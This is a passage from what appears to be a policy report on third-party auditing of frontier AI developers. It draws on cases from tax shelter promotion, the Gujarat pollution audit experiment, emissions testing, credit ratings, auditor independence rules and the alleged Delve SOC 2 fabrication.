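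The tribunal explained the size of the fine by saying that a £500,000 penalty would only have taken away the fees, so it would not have been a real deterrent. By comparison, the penalty KPMG risked by not registering OPIS was about 9 percent of its fees.

A fine deters only promoters who expect to pay it. TaxWatch's *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) judged that HMRC was unlikely to collect a £1 million penalty it had charged one promoter. The group also found no evidence that anyone had prosecuted a promoter of tax avoidance in the previous five years. Tax Adviser's *Finance Bill 2025-26* (2026) reports the view of the Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body, that most of the remaining committed promoters have at least some presence offshore.

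In March 2026 Parliament responded with the *Finance Act 2026* (2026). HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes* (2025) sets out the main changes:

- **A general ban.** Nobody may promote an arrangement that has no realistic prospect of success. HMRC can use regulations to ban others. Breaking the ban can lead to fines or prosecution.
- **Promoter action notices.** HMRC can order a bank, insurer or social media company to stop providing services that a promoter uses to sell a scheme, if the promoter has already broken a ban or a stop notice.
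- **Information notices.** HMRC can demand documents from people it reasonably suspects of being connected to a promoter. With a tribunal's approval, it can also get their bank records.

HMRC can now also impose penalties for undisclosed schemes itself, where it previously had to ask a tribunal. A separate part of the Act requires tax advisers to register before dealing with HMRC for a client.

The promoter action notice could be the most useful of these powers against an offshore seller. HMRC may struggle to collect a fine from a company abroad, but that company still needs a bank account and a way to reach British customers. The government expects the effect on tax revenue to be negligible in every year through 2030–31. A consultation put the number of suspected promoters at only 20 to 30.

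### Do broad rules hurt honest advisers?

Professional bodies supported action against promoters but objected to the bill's drafting. The accountants' institute ICAEW warned in its submission, *Finance (No. 2) Bill 2025-26 clauses 156-162* (2026), that advisers could be criminalised for honest mistakes, such as overlooking an anti-avoidance rule or receiving incomplete information from a client. Prosecutors would not need to prove that the adviser was dishonest or even careless. In comments also reported by Tax Adviser, the Association of Taxation Technicians said that it may become clear only with hindsight that an arrangement had no realistic prospect of success. The Association and the Chartered Institute of Taxation both feared that the measures would discourage legitimate advice, and the Chartered Institute expected taxpayers to make more mistakes as a result.

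HMRC's November 2025 policy paper described the measures as narrowly targeted at a small group, with a negligible effect on business. That may be how officials intend to use the powers, but an adviser has to consider what the law allows officials to do. The covered-opinion rules were also aimed at a small group, and they changed how thousands of ordinary professionals wrote emails. The objection is weaker against stop notices, because each one identifies a promoter and a scheme, so an adviser who has never received one knows that it does not apply.

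The registration rule may also miss the advisers it is aimed at. Only advisers who deal directly with HMRC have to register, so an unscrupulous adviser could avoid registering by having the client deal with HMRC instead.

### Australia after the PwC leak

Australian courts had been able to fine promoters since 2006, but the maximum fine was small for a large firm. In 2023 the public learned that a former partner at the accounting firm PwC had shared confidential government plans for a law against multinational tax avoidance. PwC had used the information to seek business from the companies the law would affect.

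In 2024 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for promoting a tax exploitation scheme from A$7.8 million to more than A$780 million. The maximum for a company is now the largest of a fixed amount, three times what it gained from the scheme, and 10 percent of its annual turnover (up to a cap). Parliament also gave the tax office six years instead of four to bring a case. A large firm will find it much harder to treat a penalty based on turnover as a cost of doing business. It is too early to judge the effect, which will depend on whether the tax office brings cases against large firms.

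### The conservation easement boom

A conservation easement is a landowner's permanent promise not to develop land. An owner who donates one to a conservation group can deduct the resulting loss in the land's value. In the syndicated version, a promoter puts land into a partnership and sells shares to investors. An appraiser claims that the land would be worth a very large amount if it were used as a mine, for example. The partnership gives up the right to build the mine, and the investors divide the deduction.

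One such partnership, Hancock County Land Acquisitions, promised investors about $7.48 in deductions for every dollar they put in. It donated an easement in August 2016 and claimed a $180 million deduction based on an imagined sand mine. It also deducted a $1.68 million premium for insurance against losing the tax benefit, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Analysis of Hancock County Land Acquisitions, LLC v. Commissioner*. Nearly ten years after the donation, the Tax Court valued the easement at $2.18 million, or 1.2 percent of the amount claimed, according to Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. Tax Court Slashes Conservation Easement Valuation, Upholds IRS Penalties on Overvaluation* (2026).

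The IRS listed these deals in December 2016. In a letter to the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2020) gave figures for the tax years before and after that date.

| Tax year | Partnerships donating land or easements | Deductions claimed | Individual investors | Appraisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 169 | not given | not given | 13 |
| 2016 | 249 | $6.0 billion | 12,000 | 23 |
| 2017 | 244 | $6.8 billion | 14,000 | 29 |
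| 2018 | 296 | $9.2 billion | 16,900 | 34 |

Deductions rose by more than half in the two years after the listing. The average syndicated deduction in 2018 was $31 million. Accounting Today's *Fans of tax breaks on green land fight congressional curb* cites a land conservation group's estimate that ordinary landowners claimed about $1 billion a year for 2,000 to 2,500 donations, or less than $500,000 per donation.

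Investors kept buying these deals even though they had to disclose them. The IRS received more than 15,000 taxpayer forms about the deals in 2018 and more than 17,000 in 2019. Forms filed in 2018 reported an average deduction of $4.87 per dollar invested. At the top tax rate of 39.6 percent, an investor who put in $100 saved about $193 in tax. If the entire deduction was disallowed, the investor owed the $193 plus a 40 percent penalty, or about $270 before interest. The deal was therefore worth buying if the chance of losing the deduction was below about 34 percent.

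The penalty for grossly overvaluing donated property had been strict since 2006, so no opinion letter could remove it. Investors bought anyway, which suggests that many of them thought the IRS would rarely win. The IRS's *Conservation easements* reports that, at trial, the Tax Court has on average allowed about 6 percent of the claimed deduction and imposed a 40 percent penalty. Bloomberg Law's *Tax Court Cuts $115 Million Easement Deduction to $176,000* (2026) describes one such ruling from February 2026. But these rulings came years after the sales, when promoters had already collected their fees.

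Promoters also urged Congress to make the IRS withdraw the listing or to restrict money for enforcement. Taxpayers then challenged the listing in court and won because the IRS had not followed the required procedure. The IRS proposed a replacement regulation in December 2022 and made it final in October 2024, according to Temple Law School's *IRS and Treasury Issue Final Syndicated Conservation Easement Regulations* (2025).

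Criminal cases led to the most severe penalties. In 2023 a jury convicted two promoters, Jack Fisher and James Sinnott, who had sold more than $1.3 billion in fraudulent deductions using inflated appraisals and backdated documents. A judge sentenced them to 25 and 23 years in prison, and both have appealed.

Congress took a simpler approach in December 2022. A partnership now generally loses its whole easement deduction if the deduction exceeds 2.5 times its partners' investment in the property, measured by their tax basis. At the top federal rate of 37 percent, a $2.50 deduction saves 92.5 cents, so an investor who pays a dollar for it loses money even if the IRS never examines the return. The exceptions include family partnerships and land held for at least three years.

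This limit works where the listing failed because it removes the buyer's profit without requiring the IRS to prove what a hypothetical mine was worth. A promoter can still try to design around it. The 2024 regulation also covers partnerships that donate the land itself instead of an easement, according to Forvis Mazars' *Syndicated Conservation Easements as Listed Transactions* (2024).

The listing did help the IRS find the buyers, but the IRS has struggled to finish their cases. Its settlement offers since 2020 have resolved 405 cases, and partnerships accepted only 32 percent of the offers. More than 1,100 cases were still open in May 2026, when the IRS (2026) announced better terms. A partnership that accepts within 90 days can deduct roughly its out-of-pocket costs and pays a 10 percent penalty. Under these terms, the investor who put in $100 and saved $193 would owe about $169 before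 interest, compared with about $254 under the typical result in court.

### Enforcement with fewer staff

Some partnerships may have refused to settle because they hoped the IRS would make a mistake. National Law Review's *Clock Beats Commissioner* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the IRS conceded a $48.3 million easement deduction in full, along with the penalties, because it had sent a notice too late. *$70M Easement Tax Break Sticks After IRS Concedes Lateness* (Farrell, 2026) reports that another partnership kept a $70 million deduction the same week because the IRS missed a deadline. The IRS has also lost penalties through misconduct. *IRS Finds Over a Dozen Cases That Lacked Supervisory Approval* (Slowey, 2026) describes an IRS review of more than 1,200 cases. In seven of them, someone had backdated a supervisor's approval of a penalty, and the IRS gave up more than $68 million.

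The IRS now has fewer people to do this work. Its workforce shrank by 25 percent in 2025, according to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). The cuts followed a short period of growth in enforcement. In fiscal year 2024, with extra money from Congress, the IRS started more than twice as many examinations of people with incomes above $400,000 as in an average year from 2019 to 2023.

Promoters of both BLIPS and syndicated easements used large partnerships, and IRS examinations of these had become rare well before the cuts. TIGTA found that the number of partnership returns showing at least $10 million in assets rose from about 140,500 in 2011 to nearly 335,000 in 2023. The share that the IRS examined fell from 2.7 percent to below 0.1 percent, or from about 3,800 examinations to fewer than 350.

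If the BLIPS client had a 0.1 percent chance of being caught, the expected cost of repaying the tax with a 40 percent penalty would be only $5,600, leaving an expected gain of about $2.6 million. The IRS does not choose returns at random, so the chance would be much higher for a client who disclosed a listed deal, though perhaps not for one who hid such a deal or used a new scheme.

The IRS has tried cheaper methods. In October 2023 it wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets had discrepancies. It accepted the explanations of 138, rejected those of 182, and heard nothing from the other 163. It did not examine any partnerships based on the responses, because it lacked staff and the legal deadline was too close.

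## What happens when the audited firm picks and pays its auditor?

Unlike taxpayers, who do not choose or pay their IRS examiners, developers in Illinois will choose and pay their auditors, as companies do in most private audit markets. An auditor who wants to keep a client therefore has a reason to write the report the client wants. The best evidence on how much this matters, and whether different rules can fix it, comes from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India.

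### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year. For the plants in the experiment, a private auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the chimney gases and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

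Almost nobody trusted the audit results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported that plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around $800. Some auditors reportedly charged as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

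The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They selected about half the plants at random and left the rest under the old rules. For the selected plants, they made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
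- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these backchecks could happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700.

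Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. The table gives the share of readings just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it.

| | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
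| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles, while the backchecks found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit. If plants had been aiming for that level to save money, the backcheck readings would have clustered there too, but they didn't. The backchecks also found more very low readings than the auditors did. This suggests that auditors often measured nothing and wrote down a number that looked legal but not suspiciously good.

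Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. When the same audit firm worked under both systems at once, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

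Six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, a change of that size is about 43 milligrams per liter of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution. The average at those plants was 191 and the limit was 30. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few plants with extremely high readings also influenced the estimate, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11.

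The dirtiest plants risked the most from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More accurate audits reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to punish bad results. In Illinois, an accurate audit may change a developer's behavior less if the developer considers a $1 million fine affordable.

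### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment could not measure the effect of each part of the new system, because every plant in it received the whole package and there were too few plants to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would have been weaker alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks. An assigned auditor could accept a bribe if there were no backchecks. If auditors were paid more but not supervised, they could keep the extra money and continue to invent readings. For an auditor who had previously measured nothing, doing the job properly cost about $520 more per audit, while average pay rose by only about $420.

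Some evidence supports two of the parts. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. The researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else could have caused the jump, but reports from the other plants showed no similar change. Auditors also became more accurate at their client plants under the old rules after a backcheck at one of them, which suggests that the risk of a second measurement mattered on its own.

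The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, mostly from lower pollution. They observed it for only two years, and they warned that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors.

Copying the whole package for AI would be difficult. Two laboratories that measure the same chimney ten days apart can expect similar numbers, but two careful, honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's risk assessment was adequate. Backchecks, and pay based on them, would work best for the parts of an AI audit that someone can repeat, such as counting how many promised tests a developer carried out.

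### More rivals, more passes

Competition usually pushes businesses to serve their customers better, which in emissions testing may mean passing the customer's car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so facilities could not compete on price.

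Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a 0.07 percentage point rise in the pass rate. Since 93 percent of cars passed anyway, this means about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed got through. The first nearby rival had about three times the effect of the average one. In a small market like AI auditing, adding a second auditor could therefore make more difference than adding a tenth.

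Bennett and colleagues did not retest the cars, so they inferred leniency from patterns in the results. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car has been driven enough since then for a valid test. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these indicators unset, while newer cars were allowed only one. The strongest evidence of leniency is that competition raised pass rates for the older cars, which were easier to manipulate, and had almost no effect on the newer ones. It also had no such effect at facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles and so had no customers to lose.

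Garages made most of their money from repairs. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same facility the following year. Maintaining and repairing a popular model could cost more than $2,200 a year, about half of which was gross profit for the garage. A garage that honestly failed a car on an $11 test could therefore lose about $1,100 a year in gross profit from other work. New facilities, which had few regular customers, raised their pass rates about four times as much as established ones did for each nearby rival.

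Companies that issue bonds also usually choose and pay the agencies that rate how likely they are to repay. Duflo and colleagues summarize two studies of this arrangement. Griffin and Tang found that at one agency, the team monitoring complex debt products after their sale judged them more accurately than the team that issued the original ratings. The ratings team worked closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

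Becker and Milbourn also found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the bond market, according to a summary by Bennett and colleagues. None of these studies assigned agencies at random, and an issuer-paid agency may know things about a company that an investor-paid one does not. But better information alone would not easily explain why ratings differ more when more money is at stake. An auditor of frontier AI developers would have very few possible clients, so it could lose much of its business if one left.

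A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the rating agencies required issuers to pay upfront. An agency then keeps its fee even if it gives a low rating, but it may still lose the next job. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on an audit's result doesn't remove that risk either.

### How auditor shopping works

A company can gain from auditor shopping even if every auditor is honest. Suppose Larkfield has not complied with its safety framework, but the evidence is hard to interpret and each auditor has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing it. If Larkfield hires n auditors and publishes only the best report, its chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. A company that has complied has a 90 percent chance of passing with each auditor. The last column of the table assumes that half of all companies comply.

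| Auditors tried | Noncompliant company gets a pass | Compliant company gets a pass | Share of passing companies that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | over 99.9% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | over 99.9% | 53% |

The public learns something from a pass when a company can try only one auditor, but almost nothing when it can try ten, because the chance that a passing company complies is then close to the 50 percent a reader would assume without any reports. Trying more auditors helps a noncompliant company less if they all tend to miss the same problems.

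Hiring ten auditors is expensive, and the Illinois publication rule makes it hard to hide a bad report. Shopping for a lenient auditor costs much less when auditors have different standards and a client can learn them in advance. Say Larkfield carried out 17 of the 20 assessments it promised, or 85 percent, and three auditors take "substantially complied" to mean at least 95, 90 and 80 percent. If a regulator picked the auditor at random, Larkfield would have a one-in-three chance of passing. If Larkfield picks, it can choose the auditor with the 80 percent threshold, pass for certain and pay for only one audit.

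The choice also affects honest auditors. The auditor with the 95 percent standard loses Larkfield and every similar client, and it can win them back only by relaxing its standard. Careful auditors in Gujarat faced the same kind of pressure to lower their prices, because others were selling reports for less than the measurements cost.

### Auditors who sold tax shelters to their audit clients

A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts fairly present its finances, including how much tax it expects to owe. If the company has bought a doubtful tax shelter, the auditor has to judge whether the tax benefit is likely to survive a challenge from the tax authority. An auditor that sold the company the shelter has already told the company that the benefit will survive.

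KPMG was one such seller. The Senate investigators questioned its ties to Deutsche Bank and Wachovia, both audit clients, according to Accounting Today's *Tax shelters come under Senate's harsh scrutiny*. William McDonough, chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US public companies, told the senators that existing rules might not ban auditors from promoting such deals to their audit clients. Mike Hamersley, a former KPMG senior manager who had helped review the tax figures in one of its audits, told Congress that the firm's shelter business had created problems for auditor independence, according to Accounting Today's *Capitol Hill hearings blast sellers of abusive shelters*.

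GAO's *Tax Shelters* (2005) measured how common it was for Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, to use tax shelters promoted by their own auditors. It matched IRS records of shelters and their promoters with the names of the companies' auditors.

| Who provided the shelter | Fortune 500 companies | Transactions | Estimated tax at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own auditor, 1998–2003 | 61 | 82 | $3.4 billion |
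| Any accounting firm, any year | 114 | 196 | $8.6 billion |
| Any provider, any year | 207 | 1,032 | $55.6 billion |

The 61 companies were about one in eight of those GAO could check. They were also more than half of the companies known to have used an accounting firm's shelter, so accounting firms often sold shelters to their own audit clients. But the shelters auditors sold accounted for only about 6 percent of the tax at stake in all the shelters these companies used. Banks, law firms and other promoters sold the rest, and they did not need an audit relationship to find buyers.

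These figures are rough. Of the $3.4 billion, $1.8 billion came from listed transactions. The rest came from other deals that taxpayers or the IRS thought were reportable, some of which may have been legitimate. The figures could also be too low, because the IRS had no promoter's name for about a quarter of the 207 companies' transactions and no estimate of the tax for many deals.

Executives bought shelters from their companies' auditors too. At 17 companies, at least one officer or director had done so. Compliance Week described a stock-option shelter that audit firms had, in many cases, sold to officers of companies they audited. The IRS linked it to 42 corporations and more than $700 million in unreported income. Such an executive may help prepare the accounts the auditor examines while depending on the same auditor to defend their personal tax return.

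The PCAOB adopted new rules in 2005. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved them the following April, and the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Approving Proposed Ethics and Independence Rules* (2006) sets out four main restrictions:

- An auditor may not charge an audit client a contingent fee for any service, directly or indirectly. Earlier rules had allowed some tax fees that depended on the decision of a court or government agency.
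- An auditor may not market, plan or give a favorable opinion on a confidential or aggressive tax transaction for an audit client.
- An auditor may not provide tax services to executives who oversee the client's financial reporting, or to their immediate families. The rule exempts people who serve only as board members.
- Before selling other tax services to an audit client, an auditor must describe the work and the fee in writing to the board's audit committee and discuss how the work might affect its independence.

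The ban on aggressive transactions covers deals that the auditor first recommended and that have avoiding tax as a significant purpose, unless they are "at least more likely than not" to be legal. KPMG and Brown & Wood had written that BLIPS met that standard. A firm willing to sign such a letter could argue that the ban did not apply, although the restriction on confidential deals might still cover the deal. The rule on contingent fees is easier to enforce because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the tax law.

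The fees that large companies in the S&P 500 paid their auditors for tax work had already fallen from about the same as their audit fees in 2001 to about a quarter of them in 2004, according to *The Changing Role of Auditors in Corporate Tax Planning*. Total spending on tax services showed no general decline, so companies seem to have taken the work to other firms. The ratio would also have fallen if audits became more expensive. All eight companies that GAO studied in detail had tightened their policies on tax services in 2002 or 2003, after the corporate scandals that led Congress to create the PCAOB.

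These reforms removed some of the most obvious conflicts, but companies still hire and pay their auditors. Congress did not require companies to change auditors periodically, although three former SEC chairmen had supported the idea. Public companies do at least have a regulator that inspects their auditors and can punish them. Illinois has created no such body for AI auditors.

### Reputation, liability and expertise

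Not every client wants a lenient auditor. In a related study of the Gujarat market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. A developer whose customers or insurers read its audit report may also prefer a respected firm, because a pass from a known audit mill would not reassure them. Reputation should matter more when a few large firms dominate a market and each has a valuable name to protect. But this did not stop Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, from approving Enron's misleading accounts, or KPMG, which had a similar reputation, from selling BLIPS.

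Legal liability can give an auditor a stronger reason to be careful if someone is likely to discover an inaccurate report. Suppose Larkfield's auditor makes a profit of $300,000 a year from the contract and expects to keep it for five more years if the report is clean. An honest but unfavorable report would put $1.5 million at risk. If a false clean report has a 5 percent chance of coming to light, the auditor's loss from being caught would have to exceed $30 million for honesty to be more profitable. At Gujarat's rate of backchecks, the chance would be 20 percent if every backcheck exposed the problem, and a loss of $7.5 million would be enough. Auditors in Gujarat could already lose their certificates under the old rules, but this did little good while nobody checked their readings.

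New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover inspections of its emissions-testing facilities in 2010, at least one per facility. It revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. The higher pass rates in crowded areas suggest that the inspections did not eliminate leniency, although they may have kept it from getting worse.

The argument for letting one firm do several jobs is that it learns more about the client. A financial auditor needs time to understand a large company's books, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that regulators who assign auditors in fields like this assign them for more than a year. The PCAOB still allows auditors to prepare a client's tax returns and give ordinary tax advice. All eight companies in GAO's case studies bought some tax services from their auditors between 2000 and 2003. This shows that the arrangement was convenient, but not that it improved the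 audits.

Expertise is even scarcer in frontier AI. A firm that has tested Larkfield's models for biological risks will probably know better than a newcomer where to look for problems. But if Larkfield's framework promises outside testing, and the firm that did the tests also does the audit, the firm's auditors will have to decide whether their own colleagues tested the models properly.

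## Have businesses that sell a pass appeared around other private audits?

In Gujarat, the auditors themselves made up the readings. Software companies that want an audit report on how well they protect customers' data often hire a separate business to prepare them for the audit. Clients of one such business have accused it of inventing the evidence.

### How SOC 2 reports work

A software company that stores other companies' data has to convince them that the data are safe. In the United States, it often does this by giving them a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. A certified public accountant examines the company's security controls, such as its limits on who can see customer data, and gives an opinion on them. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

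No law requires a SOC 2 report. Many companies get one because a contract with a business partner requires it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The partner uses the report to judge the risk of sharing data with the company. The reports are confidential, and only certain parties may use them.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main US accounting body, sets the standards for SOC 2 audits and runs a program in which accounting firms review one another's work. State boards license the accountants. Oliver writes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the Securities and Exchange Commission gets involved when public companies are affected, but that it is less clear who checks the reports private companies rely on. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) searched 24,041 AICPA peer-review records and identified 261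 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits.

There are now dozens of these vendors. Their software can connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, so the client doesn't have to take dozens of screenshots. This helps honest auditors too. But some vendors promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, although accountants don't use that term in SOC 2 examinations. Most vendors can't sign a report because they aren't accounting firms, so some have built networks of accounting firms and send their clients to them. These firms are often small and sometimes have overseas operations.

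A vendor that sends an auditor many clients has far more influence over the auditor than any one client does. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $500 on each report, and one vendor sends it 250 clients a year. If the auditor gives an unfavorable report to a client that came on its own, it risks losing $500 a year. If an unfavorable report leads the vendor to switch to another firm, the auditor loses $125,000 a year. The Illinois AI law doesn't stop an adviser from steering clients toward an auditor.

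Accountants were complaining about copied reports before the Delve case. Terry O'Brien, a director at the compliance firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026 that "any five" reports from some high-volume firms would be identical except for the client's logo. O'Brien and other critics work for firms that lose business to cheaper rivals. Vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and accessible.

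### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 to use AI to automate compliance. The company reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to say that it had left a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports open to the public. People from several client companies shared what they knew, studied the leaked files, and published their findings in March 2026 as *Delve*, under the pseudonym DeepDelver. They accused the company of fabricating evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them, and using auditors who signed without checking.

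DeepDelver's account begins with one client, which Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. When the client threatened to go to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second security certification and a 200-hour test of the client's defenses. The client could publish a web page listing its security measures before it had done any of the work, and more than half of the listed measures never existed. Delve's platform also supplied ready-made board minutes, three simulated security incidents and ten standard risks, which the client could adopt with a click. When some employees missed their training and security checks, Delve marked both as complete.

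The client was partly at fault. It knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because nobody had time to rewrite them, and it stayed quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to a customer's security questions. The client says Delve had reassured it that no client had ever failed an audit.

The leak contained 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of those reports, and DeepDelver found other shared sentences in almost as many, including one with a grammatical error in 492. News coverage, including by Corporate Compliance Insights, often said that the 493 reports were nearly identical, which is a broader claim than the count supports. Shared text of this kind is weak evidence of fraud, because clients may properly use a template to describe their own systems. The parts that an auditor is supposed to write matter more.

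| Part of a SOC 2 report | Who should write it | What DeepDelver reported finding |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The auditor | The same conclusion in every report, even where the client had not yet described its business |
| Statement by management | The client, often from a template | A standard statement for the client to sign |
| Description of the system | The client | Standard text with a short company description and diagrams added |
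| List of controls | The client, often with an adviser | The same controls, even for a client that had written its own detailed description |
| Tests and their results | The auditor | The same tests and results throughout |

The Type II reports provide the best evidence. All 259 stated that the auditor couldn't test how the client communicated major changes in staff or their responsibilities, because no such changes had happened. If each client had a 99 percent chance of getting through the audit period without a major change, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7 percent. At 95 percent, which is still generous for young companies, it would be less than one in 500,000. Every report also stated that the client had no security incidents and lost no customers during the period, and the sentence about incidents was missing the same word each time.

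Some drafts still contained random letters that someone had typed to test the system, such as "sdf" in place of a company's name, which suggests that software filled in a template. The auditors could still have done their work by testing each company and correcting the prefilled results. DeepDelver compared leaked drafts with final reports from several companies and found no change in the text except the auditor's signature. If that is true of most of the reports, the auditors either found nothing to correct at hundreds of companies or didn't check the drafts' results.

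DeepDelver estimated that over 99 percent of Delve's clients in the previous six months had their reports signed by one of two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient for ISO 27001, an international security standard. DeepDelver called both firms certification mills run from India behind US mailing addresses. A Gradient director allegedly offered to arrange both audits for less than $2,000 in total. DeepDelver also accused a third firm, Accorian, because one draft had Accorian's cover but Accorp's license number. A single draft with a mixed-up template is better evidence about whoever assembled it than about Accorian.

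### Delve's reply

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* described the company as an automation platform that doesn't issue audit reports. Delve later said that it doesn't fake evidence, and that independent, licensed firms issue the reports under their own professional standards. It also argued that its critics had ignored more than 600 automated tests and misrepresented policy templates that every compliance platform uses. In April, Kaushik and Kocalar called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on a cyberattack by someone who was not a whistleblower. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the business blog Development Corporate.

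How someone obtained the files has little bearing on whether they are genuine, and Delve had confirmed to clients in December that a document with links to draft reports was exposed. Delve's defense of policy templates is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the drafts already contained the auditor's test results.

Delve also compared itself to tax preparation software, according to Infinity Compliance. Both products help a client organize information that someone else may examine, but a company that sells tax software doesn't choose the IRS examiner. If DeepDelver is right, Delve prepared the client's answers and sent them to a firm it could rely on to accept them. KPMG and its law firm had a similar arrangement for BLIPS, in which clients received nearly identical letters from two supposedly separate advisers.

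### What happened afterward

Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, responded by removing it from its directory within about two weeks. Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x said they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that relied on flawed certifications might be liable for the consequences. The risk is greatest for companies that handle health records, because US privacy law applies to them whether or not they have a certificate.

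Delve is a defendant in at least one lawsuit. According to ComplianceHub, two people sued Mercor, Delve and Berrie AI after a data breach at Mercor, a company that pays gig workers to train AI. Berrie had used Delve for its compliance, and the complaint cites the whistleblower's allegations. *Aaron C. Christian (Dallas, TX)*, Law360's list of one lawyer's cases, places the suit in the Northern District of Texas and dates it April 5, 2026. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether the allegations against Delve are true.

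The accounting profession responded but did not rule on Delve itself. In April, the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* described arrangements with vendors that could threaten an auditor's independence, including packages in which the vendor sets the audit fee, fixed deadlines set regardless of how much work the audit needs, and heavy dependence on one vendor for clients. An auditor may also break the profession's rules if a vendor advertises a "100% pass rate" on the auditor's behalf.

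In May the AICPA told peer reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 audit is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm seems risky, the AICPA wants reviewers to select several of its audits, often about five, and compare the reports. If the firm used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, the reviewer will likely conclude that the audits don't meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review its finished work.

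Comparing reports takes little effort and should work well against a firm that copies everything, but less well against one that copies selectively. If half of a firm's reports are copies, a random sample of five has about an 81 percent chance of including at least two copies. If a fifth are copies, the chance falls to 26 percent. A new audit mill could also sign hundreds of reports before its first peer review. Because the reviewer examines the auditor's files, not the client's security, a well-written false report could still pass.

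The AICPA is also revising its broader standards for this kind of work to strengthen the requirements for evidence and risk assessment. It published the main draft in February 2026, before the Delve allegations, and had not finished the standards by August 22, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

### Why nobody noticed sooner

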